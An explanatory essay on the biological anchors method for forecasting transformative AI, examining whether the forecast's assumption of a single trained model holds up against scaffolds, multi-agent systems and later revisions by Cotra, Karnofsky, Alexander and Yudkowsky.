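# Must transformative AI be one trained model? The single-model assumption in compute-based forecasts

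## How compute forecasts get from a training run to a date

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody has a settled method for predicting when it will arrive. In one influential family of forecasts, the forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI model, then estimates the year in which somebody could afford that much. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which people in the field usually call the biological anchors report. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the human brain and its evolution as guides to the amount of computation required.

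The method estimates the cost of a single training run, which produces a single model. This is a simplification, and how much it matters depends on how a model differs from the systems people build out of models.

### Models, parameters and training

The AI models in these forecasts are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The output depends on many adjustable numbers in the calculation, called parameters. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, gives the example of a network that tells photographs of dogs from those of cats. The network starts with random parameters. Engineers feed it a million labelled pictures, and after each one an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make a right answer more likely on similar pictures.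 This process is called a training run. Afterwards, the developer can run as many copies of the finished model as the hardware allows.

Training is expensive because it takes so much arithmetic. The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers such as 3.7 and 0.02. In the simplest networks, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per input, so a network with twice the parameters needs about twice as many FLOPs to run. It usually also needs more training examples, so the FLOPs needed to train it more than double.

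Forecasters write these totals as powers of ten. 1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and each further factor of ten is an order of magnitude. The 2019 training run that used the most computation produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. Cotra estimated that it used about 1e23 FLOP and cost about a million dollars. According to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest runs probably passed 1e26 FLOP in 2025, which would be a thousandfold increase in six years.

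### From a model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. It needs other software to open files or to run and test the code it writes. Willison's *How coding agents work* defines a coding agent as software that acts as "a harness for an LLM" (a large language model), extending the model's abilities with prompts hidden from the user and tools the model can call.

Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to repair a function that fails its tests. The software combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the model as text. The model outputs a request to read a file. The software adds the file's contents to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a proposed edit, so the software changes the file and runs the tests. If one fails, the software adds the error message to the text and calls the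 model again. This repeats until the tests pass or the programmer steps in.

The base model is the trained network after all its training, and the scaffold is the software around it. An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it take many steps towards a goal, and a multi-agent system is several agents working on one task. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, divides the product similarly, into "models that reason and tools that act", with a surrounding layer that supplies the tools and manages what text the model receives.

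Claude Code users can choose among several models while the scaffold stays the same. A developer can also keep the model and improve the scaffold, which may make the product better at its job without another training run. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka judges that in many real applications the tools, memory and context management matter as much as the model, and suggests this is one reason coding agents can seem much more capable than the same models in a plain chat window. This is an engineer's judgement about a handful of products, and it doesn't measure how much a scaffold can improve a weak model's performance. Still, it is reason enough to treat the ability of a model and the ability of a system built on it as separate quantities.

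### Two curves and a crossing

In the first half of the forecast, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train a transformative model (roughly, one that would transform the world if many copies of it ran). This requirement falls over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation.

The second half is affordable computation, the most that any one developer could buy for a single run. It equals the FLOP that a dollar buys multiplied by the dollars the developer is willing to spend. Cheaper hardware raises the first number, while economic growth and enthusiasm for AI raise the second. The predicted year is when the rising curve of affordable computation meets the falling curve of required computation.

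Some invented figures show how the parts combine. If the required computation is 1e30 FLOP and a dollar buys 1e18 FLOP, the run would cost a trillion dollars. If the largest budget anywhere is a billion dollars, a thousandth of that, nobody attempts it. If algorithms then improve tenfold, the requirement drops to 1e29 FLOP, and if hardware becomes ten times cheaper, a dollar buys 1e19 FLOP. The run now costs ten billion dollars, which is just affordable if the largest budget has also grown tenfold.

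In the actual forecast, the required computation is a probability distribution, since nobody knows the true figure, while the affordable computation is a single value for each year. The probability for any given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that value. It increases as the affordable computation grows and the distribution shifts toward lower requirements.

Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to the report in 2022, gave several reasons for basing a forecast on computation. Computation can be measured in a standard unit, unlike algorithms and data. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them at scale. Training computation had also grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012.

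Computation is only one of the inputs. Karnofsky points out that a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the task that matters, and that the last of these could prove prohibitively difficult. The two curves therefore cross in the year a training run becomes affordable. Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive also requires a judgement about everything the curves leave out.

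### The six anchors

Forecasting how much compute developers can afford mostly means extending trends that people can already measure. Estimating how much a transformative model would require is much harder, because nobody had trained one by 2020. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence, and asked how much went into "training" the brain. That question has no single answer, so she worked out six, called the biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

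| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to the age of 32, corrected upwards because machines learn less efficiently. | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A network that does about ten times as much computation per second as the brain can learn from feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes. | 1e31 | 20% |
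| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and the feedback it learns from takes years to arrive. | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same large network needs hours or days of experience for each useful piece of feedback. | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same large network needs months or years of experience for each useful piece of feedback. | 1e38 | 15% |
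| Evolution | Training takes about as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. | 1e41 | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 1e15 FLOP per second. Over 32 years, or about 1e9 seconds, that gives 1e24 FLOP, only ten times the compute of the AlphaStar run. Cotra raised the figure by a factor of 1,000, to 1e27, partly because AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on ten thousand lifetimes of play.

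A second correction brought it to 1e28 FLOP. If a training run the size of AlphaStar's, or a few orders of magnitude larger, could produce a transformative model, a rich company would probably have paid for one by 2020. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and gave less probability to those between 1e23 and 1e27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and barely changed the higher anchors.

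The evolution anchor multiplies the time since the first nervous systems, about 1e16 seconds, by the computation all animals perform per second. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, performing about 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 1e21 such creatures were alive at any moment. That gives 1e25 FLOP per second and 1e41 FLOP over the whole period. She thought it very likely that this much or less would be enough, since engineers can avoid much of evolution's waste.

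The three neural network anchors together carry 65% of the weight. They share one estimate of the model's size and differ only in the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model needs before one useful piece of training feedback arrives. The horizon is about a second if the feedback concerns the next word in a sentence, but it could be years if the feedback concerns whether a research project succeeded, and each training example would then take correspondingly more compute. Varying the horizon length moves the median by seven orders of magnitude, from 1e31 to 1e38, and Cotra named it her biggest source of uncertainty.

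The weights in the table add up to 90%. The remaining 10% covers the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, which is counted as no transformative AI before 2100. The forecast probability of transformative AI this century therefore cannot go above 90%, however cheap computation becomes.

### The forecast as it stood in 2020

Combining the two halves gave a median of about 2052, meaning an even chance that someone would be able and willing to pay for the training run by then. Epoch AI reports that the probability reached 10% in 2031 and about 78% by the end of the century. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 for her estimate of when transformative AI itself would arrive. Karnofsky's summary of the same work gave roughly 50% by 2055. These differences matter little because the calculation's main input spans thirteen orders of magnitude.

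These dates are Cotra's estimates from 2020. *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report, warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux", and by 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says the report was right that AI would keep improving as training runs grew, but concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Alexander traces most of the error to the falling curve, since Cotra had expected algorithms to become around 30% more efficient each year and they became about three times more efficient.

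That correction moves the curve, but the forecast still estimates the cost of a single training run. Later forecasts kept that assumption, though the date first derived from it has been superseded. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that both Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE model used the biological anchors method to estimate the training requirement, then added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research.

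Karnofsky suggested in 2021 that developers might one day combine many systems with different abilities to do something as hard as automating science, without ever doing the one enormous training run. A scaffold around a model trained with less compute might do the same. But both approaches might need a base model that takes about as much compute to train as the one in Cotra's forecast, in which case the forecast would change little. The required half of the calculation estimates the compute for one training run of one model, which leaves open what happens to the date if the capability comes from something else.

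## What the 2020 report means by a transformative model

The training run in Cotra's forecast has to produce a transformative model, meaning a single trained model that would set off a change as large as the Industrial Revolution if people ran many copies of it. This is narrower than transformative AI, which could also be a collection of different programs. The difference matters because Cotra's case for training runs that use more compute starts from what one model would need to transform the world by itself.

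### One model in many copies

Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI by comparing its effects with those of the Industrial Revolution, as Luke Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. Cotra made the comparison measurable by requiring economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25.

In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI research podcast, AXRP, Cotra described transformative AI as "a software program or set of software programs" with that much impact. The description was deliberately vague because Open Philanthropy wanted to discuss the consequences of AI without first settling whether they would come from one program or from many, spread through the economy like the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

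Nobody can estimate the cost of training something that vague, so Cotra used a stand-in. She told Filan to picture one trained model, something like GPT-3, that people copy and use everywhere. It has to be general enough to cause the transition, but it doesn't have to be artificial general intelligence, by which she meant a program that matches people at every task. The model could be superhuman at some tasks and bad at others, and she thought it might be somewhat less capable overall than a person.

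Cotra's reference point was a virtual worker that could do any remote job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a human. She believed that copies of such a worker would be enough to transform the economy, and probably a little more than enough, but that something far less capable in many respects would not be. This is why she thought the human brain was a reasonable guide to the size of the model.

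The definition also sets a deadline, so a model counted as transformative in 2020 only if it was good enough to double that year's economy by about 2024. Because that economy used very little AI, the model couldn't rely on earlier AI systems to have automated the easier work.

Cotra acknowledged the simplification, telling Filan that a set of specialised models, combined with some ordinary programming, might transform the world before anyone could train a single model that would. If so, her estimate is closer to an upper bound than to a best guess. She also said that transformative AI might come later than her forecast, because a developer could have enough computation but lack the data or simulated environments to train on. She expected such factors to cause considerable error, but less than the uncertainty already in the calculation, whose answer spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

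### Why one model would have to learn quickly

In the third part of the report, Cotra argues that a model with a transformative impact "on its own" would probably have to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a human. She imagines two ways one model could make the economy of 2020 grow ten times faster.

The 2020 report describes two ways a model could be transformative. It could automate such a wide range of jobs that large parts of the economy could switch almost immediately to the pace at which AI workers think. Or it could be an automated scientist or engineer that speeds up research on some other powerful technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing or whole brain emulation, by far more than tenfold. That technology would then arrive within a couple of years, after which growth would accelerate sharply.

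Either way, the model does work that its training data didn't cover. A model that can substitute for any employee has to learn the details of each job after starting it, as new employees do. An automated scientist has to make sense of a complicated research field with very little human help, because human researchers couldn't keep up.

Neural networks in 2020 didn't learn like that. A professional player of a video game such as StarCraft or Dota trains for a few years, but OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota, needed 7,000 years of play. Cotra judged GPT-3 much less useful than a person for virtually any job that involves language, even after its hundred lifetimes of reading. She suspected the problem lay in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training. SGD applies the same simple rule to every example, whereas a person can reason about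 what a mistake means and change only the belief that caused it.

Cotra doubted that anyone would soon write an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do, because researchers had used SGD for decades without making it dramatically more efficient. She thought developers were more likely to use meta-learning, in which a crude algorithm such as SGD searches for a model with a better learning process of its own. Each training example is an attempt to learn something new, and the algorithm adjusts the model to improve those attempts.

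The long horizons arise because a developer training a model to learn new jobs may have to wait for it to learn a whole job before getting one useful piece of feedback. To estimate how long that might take, Cotra looked at evolution. Many animals can learn things their ancestors never encountered (dogs spend months learning to herd sheep or guide the blind), and she thought natural selection had probably refined this ability over hundreds of millions of generations. An average generation probably lasted several months or years, and she took that as her default for how much experience it would take to tell which of two similar models learned better.

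The argument is plausible, but its first step assumes both a single model and a deadline. If developers can train a separate model for each kind of job, no one model has to learn jobs quickly. If human scientists stay involved, they can help the automated scientist with unfamiliar fields. And if the change can take twenty years instead of four, developers may have time to retrain their models slowly whenever new work comes up.

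The step from evolution to a horizon of months or years is weaker, and Cotra called it naive. How many offspring an animal has depends on much more than how well it learns, so natural selection is a very noisy test of learning ability. Elsewhere in the report, she pointed out that engineers could build environments that test much more cleanly for the behaviour they want. A cleaner test should need less experience to produce a result, though nobody knew how much less.

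### Putting numbers into the formula

Cotra estimated the cost of training with one formula:

**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. A subjective second is the amount of processing that corresponds to a second of human experience. For a language model, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, this is the time the model takes to process three or four words. F × H is the computation in one training example, and K × P^α is the number of examples, where K and α are constants.

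For F, Cotra started from the brain's estimated 1e15 FLOP per second. She told Filan that she divided this by ten because a transformative model needn't match the brain in everything, then multiplied by about a hundred because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. The result is 1e16 FLOP per second.

She estimated the number of parameters, P, from the FLOP the model performs per second, F. Typical networks performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per input. Judging by the speed of human speech, reading and reactions, she thought a model would need to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that performs 1e16 FLOP per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

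The report's values for the constants, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, came from evidence about how much data existing models needed. With 3e14 parameters, P^α is about 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 training examples, or roughly two per parameter. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, training therefore takes about 6.5e30 FLOP for every second of horizon.

| Horizon | Central length | FLOP from the central values | Cotra's median FLOP | Weight |
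|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 | 20% |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 | 15% |

The model is the same in every row. A year is about a million times as long as 32 seconds, so training with the long horizon takes about a million times as much compute. Even the short-horizon run would have been unaffordable in 2020. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP, so the run's 2e32 FLOP would have cost about two quadrillion dollars.

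Her medians are lower than the hand calculation, by a factor of about 20 for the short horizon and 2 for the long one. This is because she gave the inputs wide probability distributions, combined them, and took the median of the result, which needn't equal the product of the inputs' medians. The horizons are also ranges, with the short one running from one second to 17 minutes, the medium one from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long one from about 12 days to 32 years.

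The gaps are also small compared with how much the answer changes when an input changes. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.7 without changing K reduces the compute needed for every training run by a factor of about 28.

The many copies don't appear in the formula, since copying a finished model takes no further training. The formula also has no term for tools, other models or human help. These can change the answer only by letting a developer use a smaller model or a shorter horizon. Either would save a lot of computation. A model a tenth of the size performs a tenth of the computation per second and also needs fewer examples, so training it takes about 63 times less computation.

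Cotra also applied the formula to a more modest skill, learning to play an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She set the horizon at one hour and chose a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The result was 2e25 FLOP, which would cost about $200 million. (The printed calculation uses 1e11 for the number of parameters, but the result is right for 3e9.) She wasn't surprised that nobody had built such a model, given its cost and how little it would be worth.

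This makes the long-horizon view hard to test with the evidence of 2020, because the view predicts the absence of good meta-learning. The video game example did count against one of the cheaper anchors, the genome anchor. If the number of training examples depended on the size of the genome, the same model would have cost only two or three million dollars, and Cotra thought somebody would probably have succeeded by then.

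The weights in the table come from the end of part three of the report. Some summaries give different figures, such as CeSIA's, which has 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. Cotra described the long horizon as a default that erred on the conservative side, and gave it 15%, half the weight of the medium one. The genome and evolution anchors, at 10% each, also assume that training has to produce some ability that evolution optimised, such as efficient learning. About 35% of the total weight therefore goes to versions of the forecast in which the argument from "on its own" applies more or less fully.

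### Where Cotra relaxes the condition

Cotra gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought developers might find ways to shorten a horizon of months by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Some of the methods she suggests are ordinary training techniques, such as rewarding a model for actions that human experts expect to lead to good results later, but others make it less clear that a single model is performing the task.

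She started from the view that short-horizon models could already be worth a lot. She guessed that networks trained much like those of 2020 could automate over 5% of paid work or make it far more efficient. To automate call-centre work, for example, a developer would train a language model on internet text and then on transcripts of past calls. The developer would then connect it to software that converts speech to text and back, and keep improving it with ratings from customers or supervisors. A human could take over difficult calls. None of this needs feedback over more than a few minutes, but such automation would fall far short of raising economic growth tenfold.

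Cotra suggested that a model could do harder work without longer horizons by building long pieces of reasoning out of short ones. Someone deciding whether to sell a company may think about it for weeks, but can usually explain the decision in small steps. They might say that the offer is good because the company isn't worth that much, and that it isn't worth that much because it would need far more users. A developer could train a model to take steps of this size, then chain many of them together or search through a large tree of them.

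The developer could then train the model to produce the conclusion without the intermediate steps. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way. Its network proposes moves, a search program looks ahead and finds better ones, and training brings the network's proposals closer to what the search found.

While the steps are running, a program called a scaffold has to call the model repeatedly and keep track of its results so far. In Cotra's version, this is a stage in training, and the finished product is still one model. But if the slow process already gives good enough answers, the developer could skip the last step and use the model and scaffold together.

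Her other suggestion drops "on its own" altogether. If some long-horizon abilities remained too expensive to train, she wrote, people might make up for the model's weaknesses and still get enough value from it for the impact to count as transformative. Her example was venture capital, where a model might be superhuman at studying a new company and deciding how much to invest, while human investors looked after the professional relationships that last for years. She thought parts of law, medicine and IT would divide similarly.

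How much any of this saves depends on how much long-horizon training remains, and even a small share can raise the average horizon a lot. If 1% of the examples take a year each, the average is more than three and a half days even if the other 99% take no time. Cotra also tried spreading the examples across horizons from one second to about 32 years, each ten times longer than the last. A fixed share of the examples has the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it's 20%. She was very uncertain which mix of horizons was closest to the truth, and thought that different intuitions about it explained much of the disagreement over timelines.

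She expected developers to need years to build the infrastructure and know-how for these methods, so horizons of a few minutes seemed more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She wrote that a more accurate forecast would make short horizons more likely over time, but she kept the same probabilities throughout.

Later evidence bears on the horizons but is easy to misread. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. By early 2026, models could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that this rules out the anchor based on seconds.

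METR measures what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience goes into each piece of feedback during training, so we can't infer one from the other. If a model that mostly learned by predicting the next word can do hours of work, short-horizon training has achieved more than her default would suggest. But developers now also train models on longer tasks, so it's hard to say how much of that ability comes from short-horizon training.

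Alexander's argument against the years-long horizon is better. He says most human projects don't take years, and those that do can usually be split into shorter pieces. He asks whether anyone can be sure the average AI lab employee stays more than a year. If not, a chain of people who each spend months on a project can evidently do valuable work.

### The lower bar of 2022

Cotra had been imagining a transformative model as one that could do almost everything remote workers do, scientific research in particular. This was close to Karnofsky's picture of AI systems that automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. In August 2022, she changed her mind and thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of the work in machine learning research and engineering, provided this made AI progress many times faster.

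Suppose human researchers are ten years away from building an automated scientist. If they first build AI systems that make AI research ten times faster, they'll have the automated scientist in about one year. Those first systems only have to be good at one field, but they would change the world almost as soon as an automated scientist would.

Cotra also thought AI research would be easier to automate than most fields because models can learn from an enormous amount of code. Most of the thinking behind a program shows up in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and the failed attempts behind an experiment. She therefore lowered her estimates of both the model's size and its horizon.

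The change undercut the first step of her argument for long horizons. She had decided that the first transformative models could do without efficient learning. Coding models with short horizons, doing work similar to their training, might speed up AI research enormously, and more efficient learning could come afterwards. She hadn't seen much evidence that meta-learning took less compute than she'd expected, or that SGD was close to matching human learning efficiency.

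She also gave significant weight to the new possibility that scaling up a language model to about the size of the brain would be nearly all the training required. The horizon would then be about one subjective second, for which the formula gives 6.5e30 FLOP. But researchers had also found that the best use of computation was to increase the training data in direct proportion to the number of parameters. This meant that α should be closer to 1 than to 0.8, and that a model of a given size would need more data than she had assumed.

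All this assumes that a shortage of researchers is mainly what holds back AI progress. Many important experiments need huge amounts of computation, and automated researchers would have to wait for the same chips as human ones. If chips are the main constraint, automating the researchers won't make progress close to ten times faster, and the first transformative model would have to do more than AI research.

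Cotra still wrote about transformative models in 2022, but the model in this scenario transforms only AI research, and its successors bring about the remaining changes. She also thought transformative AI was quite likely to look like AlphaGo, which combines neural networks with a search program, or like RETRO, a DeepMind language model that looks up relevant text in a database. Both ideas differ from a single network transforming the economy on its own.

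By January 2026, Cotra was describing the milestone as a population. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she proposed forecasting when there will be a self-sufficient set of AI systems, along with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that sustain them. The test is whether the AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. A model that could run a power station doesn't meet the test if people still run them all. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

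She still cared about efficient learning. In a footnote to the same post, she wrote that AI agents lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and that she didn't think the lack of a perfect scaffold fully explained this. But about a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra, by then working at METR, wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

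In another 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she proposed measuring automation by what would happen if the humans left. In her terms, AI systems are adequate at AI research if they can make any progress without people. They reach parity when removing the AI systems would slow the research more than removing the humans would, and supremacy when the research would go faster without humans. She applied the same thresholds to the production of AI, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants.

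She imagined giant teams of agents replacing a lab's staff. She thought the teams of the time would probably get stuck within weeks, but expected them to become adequate within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more. She expected only the AI systems that came after that to be able to learn new skills, including the physical skills needed to build chips and run mines, from orders of magnitude less data. In 2020 she had thought a model would need to learn efficiently before it could transform the world, but now she expected AI systems to discover efficient learning after they had taken over AI research.

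## The view that one model is a useful stand-in

Most of the people who defended Cotra's forecast didn't expect one model to transform the world. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of her report, Cotra thought many interacting technologies might be the more likely route. She and her colleagues made two claims for the single model: that it is a proxy, which should give roughly the right date, and that it is a bound, which should give a date that transformative AI is unlikely to arrive after. A proxy only has to be close, while a bound has to err in a known direction, so an argument for one doesn't automatically support the other.

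### Something concrete to price

Cotra told Filan that when she and her colleagues thought about strategy, they often pictured either one deep learning model or a cluster of similar models that together automated a lot of work. She estimated the training compute for a single model because it was "something concrete that we can get a median for". A forecaster can at least compare a single model with a brain, but would have to guess how many models a cluster contained, how large each one was and how much of the work ordinary software did.

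The forecast didn't have to be very precise either. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether there was a good case that the chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent. If there was, it would spend more on AI risk and could aim its grants at existing institutions and AI designs. If transformative AI wasn't plausible in the next 30 years, Cotra said, slower projects such as work with high school students would look better. An error of five years would rarely change that choice.

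Epoch AI calls the single model "arguably still a good proxy" for several AI systems with the same combined effect. It doesn't explain why, but the growth rates in Cotra's forecast suggest a reason. She assumed that after 2025 budgets would double every two years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half, and better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three. Together these make a given training run about 2.5 times more affordable each year. If those systems together needed a hundredth of the single model's computation, somebody could afford them about five years sooner, which is a small change in a forecast that runs from the 2030s to beyond 2100. The proxy is worse if the systems would save far more computation than that, or if something other than computation delays the single model.

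### Karnofsky's bounds

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method and didn't think it could give a best guess. The method "acts as if" developers will have one model learn the hardest tasks by brute trial and error, which he thought they almost certainly wouldn't do.

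He expected narrow systems to prove useful first. Their success would attract money, produce data about how people work with AI, and show developers what limited the systems. Larger training runs and new designs would make the systems less narrow as they spread through the economy. Eventually "some combination of AIs" would automate enough of science and technology to be transformative. He wrote that in this picture there "isn't a single 'master run'" that teaches one AI the hardest and broadest tasks.

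Karnofsky contrasted the method with climate models, which include a best guess for every major factor and add up the results. Cotra's calculation leaves out factors that are easy to name and almost certain to matter. Karnofsky thought it could still show which opinions about when transformative AI will arrive were hard to defend.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | Main reason |
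|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Some of the cheaper anchors would be affordable, but 15 years might be too short to assemble the data and environments. |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Nearly the largest runs anyone could imagine needing would be affordable, after 40 years of work on everything else. |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% | A developer could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. |

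He would have been "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics he would put the probability at 60% to 65% given that feeling, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof. The figures are therefore judgements that draw on the calculation rather than values read off its curve.

### When a single run sets a bound

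If any one of several routes is enough to produce transformative AI, it arrives when the quickest route is finished. Adding another route can make that date earlier but not later, so the date for the single-model route is an upper bound on when transformative AI arrives.

Cotra made this argument in the 2020 report, in a passage that Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) quotes at length. She called training a single model the "big model path" and wrote that by the time it was affordable, somebody would plausibly have taken it "or any cheaper route". Epoch AI describes the result as a "soft upper bound" because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to develop transformative AI.

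The argument is valid, but it applies to the date on which somebody finishes the single model, whereas the forecast's two curves cross when somebody can afford the computation. The developer can't finish until the data and training environments are ready too. A reader's comment under *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* gives the general rule, which is to take the latest date when every condition has to hold and to mix minimums and maximums where only some do. For this forecast, that gives:

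**Date of transformative AI = min(max(computation, data, environments), other routes)**

Suppose a developer can afford the computation for a single transformative model in 2045 but doesn't have good enough training environments until 2055, and a combination of specialised models would be ready in 2050. (These dates are invented.) Transformative AI then arrives in 2050. The single model's completion date, 2055, is an upper bound on that arrival, but the forecast would give 2045, when the computation becomes affordable, which is too early to be an upper bound.

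One way to preserve the bound is to allow extra time for the other inputs to catch up, as Karnofsky does when he relies on 40 years of progress in algorithms and data. Another is to show that a developer who can afford the computation can easily afford the other inputs.

Two commenters under Karnofsky's reply argued about this. One thought language models were a lucky case, because plenty of text already existed and predicting the next word was an obvious way to use it, whereas nobody knew what data would teach a model to do the hardest tasks. The other replied that a company spending $10 billion on computation could spend another $1 billion to hire 2,000 professionals, at $100,000 a year for five years, to build environments and collect data. The first answered that paying people works well for translated sentences or captioned video because these are easy to make.

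The first commenter has the stronger argument about bounds, since no budget guarantees that the data will be ready in time. But a shortage of data would probably delay the other routes too. A specialised model for biology research, for example, still needs some way to learn how to do it. If nobody can provide one, the forecast may be too early even if the single model is a fair proxy for the alternatives.

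### Why Cotra called the estimate central

Cotra had other reasons, besides a shortage of data or environments, to think the true date would be later than she calculated. Robustness testing or regulation might delay a project that could afford its computation. Specific plans also tend to run into problems that nobody noticed in the outline, and AI research might stall.

She also had reasons to expect transformative AI earlier. Specialised models might achieve it first, or developers might find an entirely different kind of AI. A single model with lopsided abilities might also take less compute to train than the one she had assumed, whose abilities were in roughly human proportions. Her projections for hardware and algorithms also stopped improving at assumed limits, whereas real progress would more likely slow down than stop.

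She thought the balance between these depended on the year. She expected the calculation to overstate the probability for 2025, because a few years is very little time to build the infrastructure for such a project. For 2075, she expected it to understate the probability, because somebody would probably have found another path to transformative AI by then. She assumed that the two effects roughly cancelled for years near the middle of this period, and called the result a "rough central estimate". She put the plausible range for the median at 2040 to 2080.

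This was a judgement about how far to trust the calculation, and Cotra admitted to "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations". Some of her technical advisers still thought the probabilities were too low. They gave more weight to the anchors that required less compute, and some were more confident that the estimate was an upper bound because there were other routes to transformative AI.

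The cancellation also depends on the date. If better figures move the crossing from the 2050s to around 2030, people have much less time to assemble the missing inputs or find another route. Cotra's reasons for distrusting the early part of the curve then apply to the middle as well, so forecasters can't carry the adjustment over unchanged.

When she weighted the anchors, she treated each one as covering both the specific method she described and a broad range of unknown methods of about the same difficulty. A team of specialised models that took 3e34 FLOP to train would fall under the medium-horizon anchor, although the formula describes a single network. To the extent that she had already counted such teams, using them as a reason to expect an earlier date counts them twice. This makes it hard to say how much the 2052 median depends on there being one model.

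### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue in which he also writes Open Philanthropy's lines. His main complaint is that the computation needed for AI depends on how much people know about building it, and nobody can graph that knowledge. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated the brain's computing power in 1988 and, on Yudkowsky's reading, predicted human-level AI for 2010. Alexander's review says that computers reached Moravec's figure in 2008 but human-level AI did not follow.

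The Open Philanthropy character asks whether the calculation at least provides a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that a bound would require the method to work, which he doubts. He suspects that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. The first real success might contain "a significant component that isn't a neural network", in which case the formula's inputs might not describe it.

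He also thought the forecast put transformative AI too late. Researchers look for the method that takes the least time and resources, and knowledge mostly accumulates, so the resources needed should keep falling. His example was mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into smaller parts and uses only some of them for each input. If it worked, engineers might train "slices of brains" on fewer examples. Many developers have since adopted the technique, but they generally still train the parts together in one run, which now takes less compute.

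The Open Philanthropy character then points out a tension. If training one big model would work, the estimate is an upper bound, and methods that need less compute make the true date earlier. If it might not work, the estimate is not an upper bound, but there is also no reason to call it predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice" in this. He now says that the biological estimate tells us almost nothing about the date, and that his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on the estimate, favours an earlier date.

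That concession makes the objection a much weaker argument for short timelines. Alexander's review adds that a new approach could also need more computation. Deep learning needed more than Moravec expected because he hadn't imagined an enormous training phase.

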